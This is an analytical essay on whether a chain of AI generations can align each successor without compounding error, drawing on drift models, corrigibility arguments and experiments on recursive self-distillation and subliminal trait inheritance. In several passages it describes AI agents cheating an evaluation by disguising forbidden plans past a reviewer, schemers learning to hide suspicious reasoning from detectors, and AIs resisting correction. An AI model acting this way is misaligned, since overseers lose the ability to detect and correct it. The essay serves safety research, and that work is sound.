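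People also disagree about whether a far-superhuman AI would make every safeguard fail at once. In the 2013 debate, one participant recommended many layers of security, each fallible. Another replied that perfect correlation was virtually certain, because a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeats every layer. The first participant thought this gave the AI magical powers. He was right that an extra layer helps unless the correlation is perfect, but the table shows that it may help very little. Small steps are partly a response to the second participant's argument, since they aim to keep each AI close to the level of its overseer.

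One shared blind spot can correlate failures both between checks and between steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every check, at every step, is blind to the same fault, and that otherwise the checks catch everything. If each step has a 10% chance of producing a bad successor, the average risk per step is 1% and the total over 100 steps is 10%. That total is much lower than the 63% from an independent 1% risk at each step, because the failures are correlated between steps, but much higher than the 1.0% from three independent checks, because the checks fail together.

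### Is multiplying the steps a fallacy?

Yudkowsky himself has warned against arguments that closely resemble the compounding one. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many stages that an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny probability.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, uses an example from August 2015. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or at most 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%. The low starting estimate might have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that a candidate who had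 already passed four stages would still have only even odds at each remaining one.

Yudkowsky identifies three problems, all of which could affect a chain of AIs. One is that people don't raise their confidence in later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. Someone who gives each of 20 steps a 5% risk gets a total risk of 64%, but if 19 generations had succeeded, the method would look more reliable than it did at the start. Treating the 5% as the average of an uncertain rate, as in the Beta(1, 99) example above, lowers the total to 51%.

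People also overlook alternative routes. A failed step isn't necessarily the end if a later generation can repair the damage.

People avoid extreme probabilities when they make estimates. To keep the total risk of failure at 5% over 100 steps, each step has to succeed 99.95% of the time, and few people would guess a number that high. Anyone who lists enough steps can therefore make failure look certain, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

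Yudkowsky called the blogger jefftk's estimate of the prospects for cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, a ridiculous example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk defended the method, replying that he had multiplied conditional probabilities, each assuming that everything before it had gone well. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought that breaking a problem into steps usually works better than guessing at the whole. Businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many potential customers will get through each step toward a purchase.

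That defence also partly applies to the compounding argument. Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact by the chain rule, and if the plan goes ahead, the generations will be real events rather than divisions a sceptic has imposed on a story. However, a business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, whereas nobody has measured ε, so the product is only as reliable as the guess used for ε.

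The charge of fallacy can be made against optimists as well as pessimists. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes it against an optimist who split the case for catastrophe into five stages. Even if each stage had an 80% chance of going wrong, multiplying those chances would give only about a one in three chance that all five did. Splitting an outcome into stages that must all happen makes it look unlikely, whether the outcome is catastrophe, as in that argument, or success, as in the chain of AI generations.

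In a fictional dialogue published online, a pessimist says that two dozen things will change when AIs become stronger than people, and that humans won't get them all right at the first attempt. The other character replies that 24 independent successes at 95% each have a combined probability of only 29%, yet image generators exist even though they also have to get hands, birds and composition right. Image generators get all of these right because they share one training method that generalises. If alignment generalised as well, one good method might work across many steps, and multiplying separate guesses would be far too pessimistic. But image generators improved through many visible failures, which their makers could safely correct.

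### What generations have in common

Whether AI generations are more like 100 separate gambles or one shared bet depends on what passes from one to the next.

| | What generations share | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Much of the human-written text they learn from | More text and training tasks come from earlier AIs |
| Methods | The basic recipe of learning from text, then from examples and feedback | Each training run is new, and AI researchers may change the recipe |
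| Evaluators | Standard tests, and judges that may descend from the same model as the trainee | Each approved successor becomes the next judge |
| Aims | The developers' written instructions | How each generation interprets them |
| Situation | Often the same company and the same commercial pressures | New abilities, new opportunities to do harm and less human checking |

Shared data can give different generations the same flaws. Dung and Mai describe research into why models behave badly in general after narrow training. Researchers traced this behaviour to "evil" characters that the models had picked up from their initial training text. Every generation that learns from similar text might have the same weakness. Developers could correct it for all later generations if it became apparent early, but otherwise the whole chain would have it.

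Shared methods make a clean record somewhat informative about later steps, but the evidence is limited. Wu and colleagues point out that testing one trained model doesn't validate the procedure that produced it, because the next run involves new random events. To learn about the procedure, the builder has to repeat the training and compare several results. A chain that trains one successor per generation gets only one result from each slightly different procedure.

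Evaluators matter most in a chain of AI generations. If a successor and its judge descend from the same model, they may share blind spots, which would raise the risk of failure at that step. A judge from a different model family would help, but other companies' models may have learned from much of the same text.

A rough estimate can treat the two columns separately. If c is the chance of a fatal flaw in what the generations share, and r is the fresh risk that each step adds, then:

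total risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − r)ⁿ

With c at 5% and r at 0.1%, the total risk is 6.9% over 20 steps, 14% over 100 and 65% over 1,000. In a short chain, most of the risk comes from c, so developers gain more from testing the shared method before the chain starts than from making each handover slightly safer. In a long chain, most of the risk comes from r. The formula assumes that r stays constant, but new abilities and new judges could raise it along the chain.

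## Can later generations repair earlier errors?

The formula 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ treats a chain as lost after its first failed step, which is right if failures can't be repaired. Suppose instead that each step breaks 1% of the intact chains and repairs 10% of the broken ones. The broken share then levels off at about 9%, however many steps follow. With no repair, 63% of chains would be broken by step 100. If each step repairs only 0.1% of the broken chains, the broken share eventually climbs to about 91%.

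A chain of AIs is unlikely to repair a complete failure by itself, because the repair would fall to the AI that failed or to a successor it approved. People or older AIs that still had the power to intervene would have to do it. Repair is therefore more likely for small errors, which a generation that is still mostly sound might correct before they add up.

### Drift with and without correction

In a simple model, an AI's aims are a point on a line, with the intended aims at zero, and each generation adds a random error to the aims it inherits. The errors follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, and the aims are acceptable if they are within 10 of zero. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance from zero after n generations is √n rather than n. After 100 generations it is 10, and about 32% of chains are outside the acceptable range, while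 about 58% have been outside it at some point. All of the 58% count as failures, because an AI with the wrong aims has no reason to correct them.

Suppose instead that each generation undoes a tenth of the error it inherits before adding its own. The spread eventually levels off because larger errors get larger corrections. If the spread is σ at one step, the variance at the next is 0.81σ² + 1, so the spread levels off at about 2.3. The tolerance is more than four times that, so at any given step only about one chain in 76,000 is outside it.

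Correction works less well against bias, meaning an error that leans the same way every time. For example, a training method might always make successors a little too eager to please. If each generation adds a bias of 0.5 and nobody corrects it, the average chain is 5 from zero after 10 steps and 50 after 100. If each step also undoes a tenth of the distance from zero, the average levels off at 5, where the correction equals the new bias. With a bias of 1, the average settles at 10, on the edge of the tolerance.

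This table shows the share of chains outside the tolerance. In the last row, each step also has a 0.1% chance of throwing the chain so far off that it never returns.

| What happens at each step | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, no correction | 0.2% | 32% | 75% |
| Random error, a tenth undone | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Random error and a bias of 0.5, no correction | 5.7% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
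| Random error and a bias of 0.5, a tenth undone | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Random error and a bias of 1, a tenth undone | 5.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Random error, a tenth undone, 0.1% chance of a jump | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The last row repeats the compounding argument, with jumps in place of step failures. In an online discussion, someone illustrated such a jump with a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers on the ground can change almost anything about the probe, even the programming language it accepts, as long as it can still receive their signals. If they upload instructions that don't work, the probe stops responding to signals and can't be repaired. Correction can remove gradual drift from ε, but not the jumps. A long chain still needs the chance of a jump to be tiny, or to fall fast enough that the sum of the risks is small.

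### A basin around corrigibility

A process that corrects part of its own error has a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which it moves towards the same end state. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that corrigible AIs would have one. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control.

Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors inherit the distortion and may add more. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences instead. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it tries to improve it. Christiano compares a chain of such AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine,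 where a stumble to one side leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam, which is closer to the usual picture in AI safety.

He concluded that if small deviations shrink, developers can treat failures as separate events and need not worry about every slight imperfection. He also thought this answered the problem of drift in his own amplification plan, as long as no drift is large enough to destroy the corrigibility that corrects it.

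The argument doesn't cover every AI with nearly the right aims. Suppose an AI shares people's long-term values almost exactly and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. A slight difference in values then makes the AI and its overseer adversaries and gives the AI a reason to resist correction just when it needs correcting.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out what the process needs:

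- The AI must be willing to change whatever it uses to choose between outcomes. It can't use its present goals to judge the change, because by those goals any replacement looks worse.
- The changes must aim at what people want, which requires the AI to care what they want as well as to know it.
- Repeated changes must make net progress without ever leaving the basin.

The post suggests that any sufficiently capable AI that starts close enough to alignment would work out that it should keep learning human values. A participant in the 2013 debate had already questioned this kind of reasoning, arguing that an AI can learn what its designers intended just as it can learn the mass of the Moon, and that neither fact will motivate it unless something in its design makes it care. Intelligence might therefore speed up correction in an AI that already wants it, but it doesn't make an AI want it.

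The width of the basin is unclear. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and says that developers have to build AIs whose likely successors all stay inside. Sceptics reply that a mind can change in an enormous number of directions, and that stability in all of them would be a remarkable coincidence. One answer is that training and self-modification probably move a mind in only a few of those directions, so it needs to be stable only in those few. Nobody has identified the relevant directions for a real system.

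Ryan Greenblatt extends the idea beyond corrigibility in Redwood Research's post on deferring to AIs, because an AI that willingly accepts correction can still make a catastrophic strategic mistake. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and the first AIs would not have to be perfect. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but thinks it may be very hard to get into. If it doesn't exist, people couldn't leave it to AIs to make later AIs more trustworthy, and would need another end point, such as a pause of several decades while humans work on alignment.

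Staying in the basin takes effort that could have gone into making AIs more capable. Greenblatt measures this effort as a "tax". It could be negligible if someone finds a method that keeps working, or it could mean ten times as much work on trustworthiness as on capability. He expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because he thinks work on trustworthiness depends more on thought and less on computing power than work on capability does. The AIs could also gain time, for example by making agreements with rivals. He guesses that, after a good start, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month.

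That estimate doesn't include the probability of a good start, which depends partly on whether the first AIs are schemers. It also depends on someone covering the tax, which in the drift model is what correction takes. If a developer in a race covers half the tax and each generation undoes only a twentieth of the inherited error, a bias of 0.5 is enough to bring the average chain to the edge of the tolerance.

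### Copies that check one another

Clymer expected critics to object that errors would build up along the chain, and responded by comparing the process to a ball in a bowl. Each step may push the ball a little up the side, because an AI's goals shift slightly or its reasoning starts to falter, but a generation that watches for this can push it back. He suggested that each generation create a diverse population of AIs likely to go wrong in slightly different ways. They could examine one another's behaviour and internal workings and fix the faults they found. He said he didn't know whether the AIs could do this.

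Diversity would help most with random error. If nine AIs make independent errors and the successor inherits the average, the typical error per step falls to a third. Even without correction, only about 0.3% of chains would then be outside the tolerance at step 100, compared with 32% for chains with a single AI at each step. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all nine share, and AIs descended from the same model probably share many.

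Christiano had worked out a related scheme in 2016, which he called reliability amplification. He needed it because his plan builds a stronger AI out of many copies of a weaker one, and one bad contribution can spoil the result. If each of ten contributions has a 1% chance of being bad, the combination is bad nearly 10% of the time, and after a few more rounds the chance of failure approaches 100%.

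Christiano's remedy is to have three copies discuss a decision, propose one action each and vote on the proposals. If two sound copies always recognise a good proposal, a bad decision requires at least two bad copies, which happens about 3ε² of the time, or 0.03% when each copy's chance ε of being bad is 1%. If sound copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the risk stays at 1%. He hoped for a result between these two, since even a small advantage over chance reduces the risk, and repeating the procedure might reduce it further.

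With ten contributions and a perfect vote, the outcome depends on whether the first AI's failure rate is above or below about 0.35%. Below that threshold, the risks shrink so quickly that their sum stays small. For example, if the first AI fails 0.1% of the time, combining ten copies raises the rate to about 1%, and the vote lowers it to about 0.03%, so the next AI is more reliable than the first. Above the threshold, a few generations are enough to ruin the chain. If the first AI fails 1% of the time, combining ten copies raises the rate to 9.6%, and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%. The next generation then fails 13% of the time, and the one after that 86%.

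Real votes would be less reliable, and Christiano listed most of the reasons himself. Many questions have several good answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, the copies may have no way to single out the bad one when those with different good answers can't agree. The copies must also have similar abilities, because a malicious superintelligence would probably get its way in a discussion with two friendly humans. Long plans are harder, since choosing one copy's first move can commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think.

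Voting makes things worse on any question that most copies get wrong. If 60% of copies get a question wrong, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65% of the time. Voting therefore helps with random lapses in individual copies but does harm when the copies share a flaw.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether an institution run by AIs could pursue fixed values for millions of years. The values would be easy to store, because digital error correction uses redundant data to detect and reverse damage. A stored description of them, or even a whole stored AI, could last for billions of years with almost no chance of an error. But a working AI also has to learn. If its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them even though the stored copy is intact.

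*AGI and Lock-in* proposes returning AIs to a well-tested state after each task, where the task allows it. For difficult decisions, an institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief them differently and let them discuss the question. A majority vote among AIs with slightly different backgrounds could remove random drift. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

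A reset removes all of the accumulated error, rather than a tenth of it. The paper assumes AIs of roughly human level, and its most cautious options are to keep AIs away from ideas that might change their values, or even to halt technological progress. But a chain of AI generations can't rely on resets in the same way, because it exists to produce AIs with new abilities, and a reset to A₀ would throw those away.

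A chain could keep a fixed reference point by storing a copy of A₀. Each generation could then compare its successor's interpretation of the developers' instructions with A₀'s rather than with its own. This would expose drift that occurs even though every successor passes its builder's test. It would help less with situations that A₀ can't understand, which become more common as the generations become more capable.

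### AIs that repair other AIs

Agents can already fix some faults in other models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger test with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

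For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on an open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the others and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. A monitor blocked methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

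On all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For deception they closed an average of 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. In total, 28 researchers submitted ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

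The experiment that most resembles a step in the chain used a weaker AI to repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

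This shows that a model can correct a slightly more capable one, which the plan needs. But the gap was only two points on an index where the record has recently risen by about 14 points a year. The early Opus had also already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 optimised the model's score in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the 65% figure comes from the same kind of test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a real successor would go through.

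Repairs also had side effects. In the main experiment, the models' scores for following precise instructions fell on all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The evaluator accepted these methods because each drop was within the margin of error. In a long chain, drift accumulates through small losses that no single check can distinguish from noise.

Another monitor found that the agents also tried to cheat, with 39 attempts among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. None of the attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation itself. They also expect repair to slow down relative to capability, because some faults may appear only during days of work, and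 finding them would take long, expensive tests. Their agents also can't work on a fault that has no benchmark.

### Errors that the repairer can't see

In the 2013 debate about self-modifying AI, one participant argued that nobody should assume a fault would survive a billion rewrites, because the fourth or tenth generation may find what the original designers missed. Another replied that this argument fails for faults in the part of an AI that judges changes. An AI that mislabels faults has no reason to find the one causing the mislabeling, and may approve changes that add more.

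In the drift model, such a fault is damaging because correction pulls a chain towards whatever the judge takes to be zero. If the judge's zero is 10 away from the intended one, even perfect correction can bring the chain to the edge of the tolerance and hold it there. The participant who had argued for repair answered that he wasn't promising success, only denying that compounding makes failure nearly certain. He was right about that, but his reply does not settle which faults a chain could repair.

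Deliberately hidden faults are harder to repair. Clymer hopes that a builder can detect an AI that plans to behave well now and defect later. A critic asked what the builder would do after detecting one. Training the model until the suspicious thoughts disappear may only teach it to hide them, leaving the builder without evidence. Others in the discussion preferred using the detector only to choose between models, so that the builder would discard a model caught scheming and train a new one by a different method.

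Suppose half of all candidate models scheme, and the detector flags 80% of the schemers and none of the honest models. If training against the detector only teaches concealment, every model passes and half of them still scheme. If the builder discards flagged models instead, about 17% of those that pass are schemers. Discarding has this advantage only if the training method produces honest models reasonably often. If 99% of candidates scheme, so do about 95% of those that pass. Critics have argued that a builder who keeps adjusting the method after each rejection is also optimising against the detector, only more slowly.

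Jeremy Gillen makes a broader objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares alignment to building a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. You can fix every leak that appears there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the work is predicting how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthening the ship to match. Shipbuilders can do this because they understand waves and steel. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's aims will change once it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own reasons for acting.

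Gillen therefore expects repair to go well at first and then run out of visible problems to fix. This doesn't change much if the AI sincerely wants to help, because it too has to guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. In the drift model, this would mean that only some components of the error are visible. If each generation corrects nine components out of ten and the tenth drifts freely, about 32% of chains are still outside the tolerance at step 100.

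He accepts that each problem found and fixed improves the odds, but thinks the gains level off early, and concludes that repair by trial and error is nearly certain to fail. He based this estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test and still cause trouble later, then judging how many were plausible. He admits that an exercise that rewards finding flaws may overstate them. So he makes a strong case that fixing visible faults reveals little about hidden ones, but a much weaker case for how many hidden faults there are.

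Anthropic's experience fits the distinction. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that a pattern of biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models, perhaps because of changes in training. But its tests before release had not shown that misalignment this severe was present. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at those behaviours, an ordinary repair made after the fault had become visible.

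Yudkowsky also doubts that overseers would detect errors. He imagines a chain of people, each 20 IQ points below the next, in which those at the bottom may never get honest reports from those at the top, and so may not learn of errors that need repair. He also thinks that an AI able to do a first-rate alignment researcher's work would already be reflecting on its own mind and reorganising itself. If so, the dangerous jump could come at the start, before there is a later generation to undo it. Clymer wouldn't be surprised if this happened by default, and regards preventing it as the main job left for humans.

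Even if each generation aligns its successor fairly well, the chain might still lose the original aims. One commenter compared this to our descent from fish over hundreds of millions of years. Each generation closely resembled its parents, yet people now care about religion, national prestige and which words children hear. The commenter thought AI successors could diverge even more, because they lack the biological constraints that fish and humans share.

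Fish did not try to keep their descendants' aims the same, so the comparison describes drift without correction. The commenter allowed that engineers might find ways to reduce drift, but doubted that societies would cooperate well enough to use them. Competition between AIs could also push a whole society of them in one direction, even if most still cared about people. Only strong enough correction can contain such a steady bias.

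### A quality score that never falls on average

Under the quality-score rule from the 2013 debate, repair is part of approving a successor. Scores run from 0 (irreversible failure) to 1, and no AI may build a successor with a lower expected score than its own, so the share of intact chains never falls below the first AI's score. The idea comes from the theory of martingales, quantities whose expected next value equals their present value.

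The guarantee doesn't require failures to be independent. Any chance of getting worse has to come with a chance of getting better, so the chains that survive a risky step must end up safer than before. Suppose the first AI scores 0.95 and each step has a 1% chance of irreversible failure. To keep the average at 0.95, the surviving chains have to reach about 0.96 after one step and 0.999 after five. A sixth such step would need a score above 1, so it isn't allowed under the rule. To continue, the chain has to make its steps safer, which is another form of the condition that the risks have a finite sum.

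This supports the objection that the rule only restates the problem. The proposer did suggest that an AI could combine the risk to humanity with its knowledge of the world and of people's wishes in a single score, and act only when it didn't expect that score to get worse.

Yudkowsky couldn't see where the initial statistical guarantees would come from, since every new generation changes the conditions that the tests covered. The proposer answered that some statistical tests don't need every case to come from the same conditions. But these tests still need a score to measure, and each AI would have to estimate that score with its own judgement. If that judgement drifted, the estimate could stay at 0.95 at every step while the chain's real chance of staying intact fell towards zero.

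## What is known about the failure rate of a single step?

Nobody has measured ε for a chain of AI generations, because humans still approve every new model. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model for several rounds on its own answers or on another model's. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that models repeatedly trained on their own safe answers became far more likely to help with harmful requests.

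### Models trained on their own safe answers

The method, called self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees a request together with a short cue, while the student sees only the request and learns to answer as the teacher would. The cue normally contains something useful, such as feedback. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round.

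Abdel Sadek and colleagues used cues with no obvious connection to harm, such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls". They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests. Before training, both models refused these requests or answered them safely, with or without the cue. They then measured how often the trained models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test, none of which appeared in the training.

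In the strongest setting, where the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. In a milder version, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied the probability of each next word. "Excellent" then raised compliance to between 47% and 57%, and the owl cue raised Qwen3's to 73%. The models did as well as before on mathematics and instruction-following tests, so capability tests alone would not have revealed the change.

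The wording of the cue made a large difference. With "Do not help with my request" as a control, compliance fell or stayed about the same. Compliance also did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher in every round, so the problem came from each round building on the last.

The training requests mattered too. In what the researchers call preliminary exploration, randomly generated harmless requests did not cause misalignment. But the researchers could also calculate which harmless requests would push a model towards unsafe answers. Training on those alone raised Phi-4's compliance to 70% in both versions of the method. Qwen3's rose to 53% in the milder version and 83% in the stronger one. Random harmless requests did not reliably protect a model when they made up most of the training set. With 15 harmless requests and five harmful ones, compliance in the stronger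 version reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4, although Qwen3's fell to 14% in the milder version.

In a more realistic test, another model played a user who responded to the answers and was instructed to be positive and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

The effect also grew with size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Compliance fell in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. This is a concern for a plan whose later models are more capable, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend because the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to increase.

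Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the change. They found that the trained models differed from the originals mostly in those first words, which often determine whether a model refuses. In the drift model, this would be a bias, since every round shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

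The figures show how bad the effect can get, not its usual size. The researchers discarded models that produced gibberish, then reported results from the training stage that scored worst on safety on a separate set of questions. They also gave the models no safety training between rounds, though a careful developer probably would. SORRY-Bench measures whether a model refuses, which is only loosely related to whether it has the intended aims or would check a successor faithfully.

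Even so, the experiment shows why no single value of ε could apply to every chain. The same models, trained on the same 20 requests, became unsafe with one harmless cue and stayed about as safe as before with another. The failure rate depends on the training recipe, and a change to the recipe that looks trivial can have a large effect.

### Self-improvement without retraining from scratch

Other experiments find that safety declines as systems improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated, and safety fell in all of them. Measurements during training showed a gradual, cumulative decline.

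*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with unmodified versions of the same agents, built on three different models. In 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the originals had 833 (24%). The tasks came from a process designed to provoke failures, so neither rate measures how often such agents fail in ordinary use, and the difference between the rates is more informative. Only the modified agents failed on 514 tasks, and only the originals failed on 242, so self-improvement added about twice as many failures as it removed.

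Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *SAHOO*. They had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, prompting it after each cycle with a list of the answer's faults. They measured drift from the first answer with an index that combined differences in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern. The average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the 0.44 they had set as the danger level. Quality rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but only 4% in truthfulness. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of them were fabrications.

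It is hard to conclude much about a chain from this. Each cycle applied a new prompt rather than training a new model. The index measures changes in answers, so it can count improvements as drift, and it can miss wrong aims that a model had from the start. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They also ran no comparison without their safeguards, so they can only suppose that drift would have been worse. Some of their figures conflict too. In one place they report that 27.5% of tasks reached a stable answer, and in another that 91.5% did.

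A survey, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, sorts the dangers of self-improvement into six overlapping kinds:

- The system's priorities shift away from its intended goals.
- Later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- False or malicious information enters the system's stored experience.
- Updates weaken a safety rule that used to hold.
- The criteria for judging updates change or were biased from the start.
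- Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

The survey's main test is whether a failure affects later versions. Suppose two coding agents each find a way around a permission check. If one does it once and keeps no record, while the other saves the trick as a reusable skill, scores well with it, and passes it on to a model trained on its work, only the second failure matters for a chain. Gong and colleagues caution that many well-known safety experiments "do not necessarily demonstrate risk accumulation under RSI" (recursive self-improvement). They also point out that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that one passed it to another, because all might have picked it up from a common source.

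### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Researchers can trace inheritance more directly by giving the first model an unusual trait and tracking it. Earlier work showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, which is called subliminal learning. For example, if a model that prefers owls writes number sequences, another model trained on them may start to prefer owls too.

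Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended this to ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They threw away every output that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers used to train the next, and so on.

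The first model mentioned owls in all of its answers to 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. On average across three chains, the rate fell to 56% in the next generation, then by about 10% of its previous value per generation, reaching 21% by the tenth. Ten rounds of strict filtering did not remove the trait, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether it would eventually disappear or level off.

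A model could also carry the trait without showing it in its answers. The researchers had trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt, an instruction that precedes each conversation. When they removed that prompt, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in any of 180 answers. But on every question, the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activity, the original mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the prompt. A safety check based only on answers given without the system prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

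Vo and colleagues' experiment has a narrow scope. They chose two of their three chains because most of the first model's outputs survived the filter, so the results don't show what a typical chain would do. In a separate chain where almost nothing survived the filter, the trait died out. The experiment also used a harmless trait, and every generation was as capable as the last.

It is also unclear how far subliminal learning extends beyond experiments like this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student copies a steering vector, a direction in the teacher's internal activity that shifts its behaviour. According to Vo and colleagues, that paper found the effect reliably only when training adjusted a small add-on to the model, and another group found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted the whole model. Early experiments mostly failed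 to pass traits between different kinds of model, though later work succeeded with ordinary text instead of numbers. A successor trained from scratch might therefore inherit less than these students did, but nobody has shown that it would inherit nothing.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and general misalignment. Vo and colleagues trained a model on examples of a trait and then repeatedly trained on its outputs, while another model scored how strongly the trait appeared. They report that the traits faded or held steady, and that in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

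This looks like the opposite of what Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, but the studies were designed differently. In both studies where traits mostly faded, each round began with a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait had to be relearned each time to persist. In the study where safety collapsed, the researchers kept updating the same model, and every change stayed in it. Restarting from a clean copy seems to act as a partial correction. Vo and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment without the restart to see whether traits would then grow. Until someone does, the restart is only one possible explanation for the different results, since the traits and training methods also differed.

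### Weak supervisors and intermediate models

Unlike these experiments, OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, which Aschenbrenner helped run, included a successor more capable than its teacher. The researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's potential accuracy with correct labels was recovered.

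*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports a test on chess puzzles that resembles a short chain. The strong model recovered much of the performance gap when the weak model was close to it in size, but little when the weak model was far smaller. The researchers therefore had the weak model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one, which trained the strong model. Using these two intermediate models gave substantially better results than having the weak model train the strong one directly, especially for the largest strong models.

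This supports the idea that small steps can work better than a large one, but it provides little evidence about ε because the researchers measured accuracy on puzzles with known answers. A chain of AI generations has to pass on aims, which have no answer key.

The idea soon moved into practical training. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a cycle in which data from one aligned model helps train a stronger one, whose improved data then trains the next. The report credits the cycle with steadily better models, but it measures their quality and not how often the cycle passes on a flaw.

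In later work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic method fails when conditions change between training and use, and that the strong model often does worse than its weak supervisors. Their alternative learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and it beat other methods by over 30% in the changed conditions. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly estimates, before training, when a weak teacher can be trusted. Such methods could lower the risk per step, but every successor in a chain faces conditions that its overseer has not, so their performance under changed conditions matters most.

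### How many clean trials would be enough?

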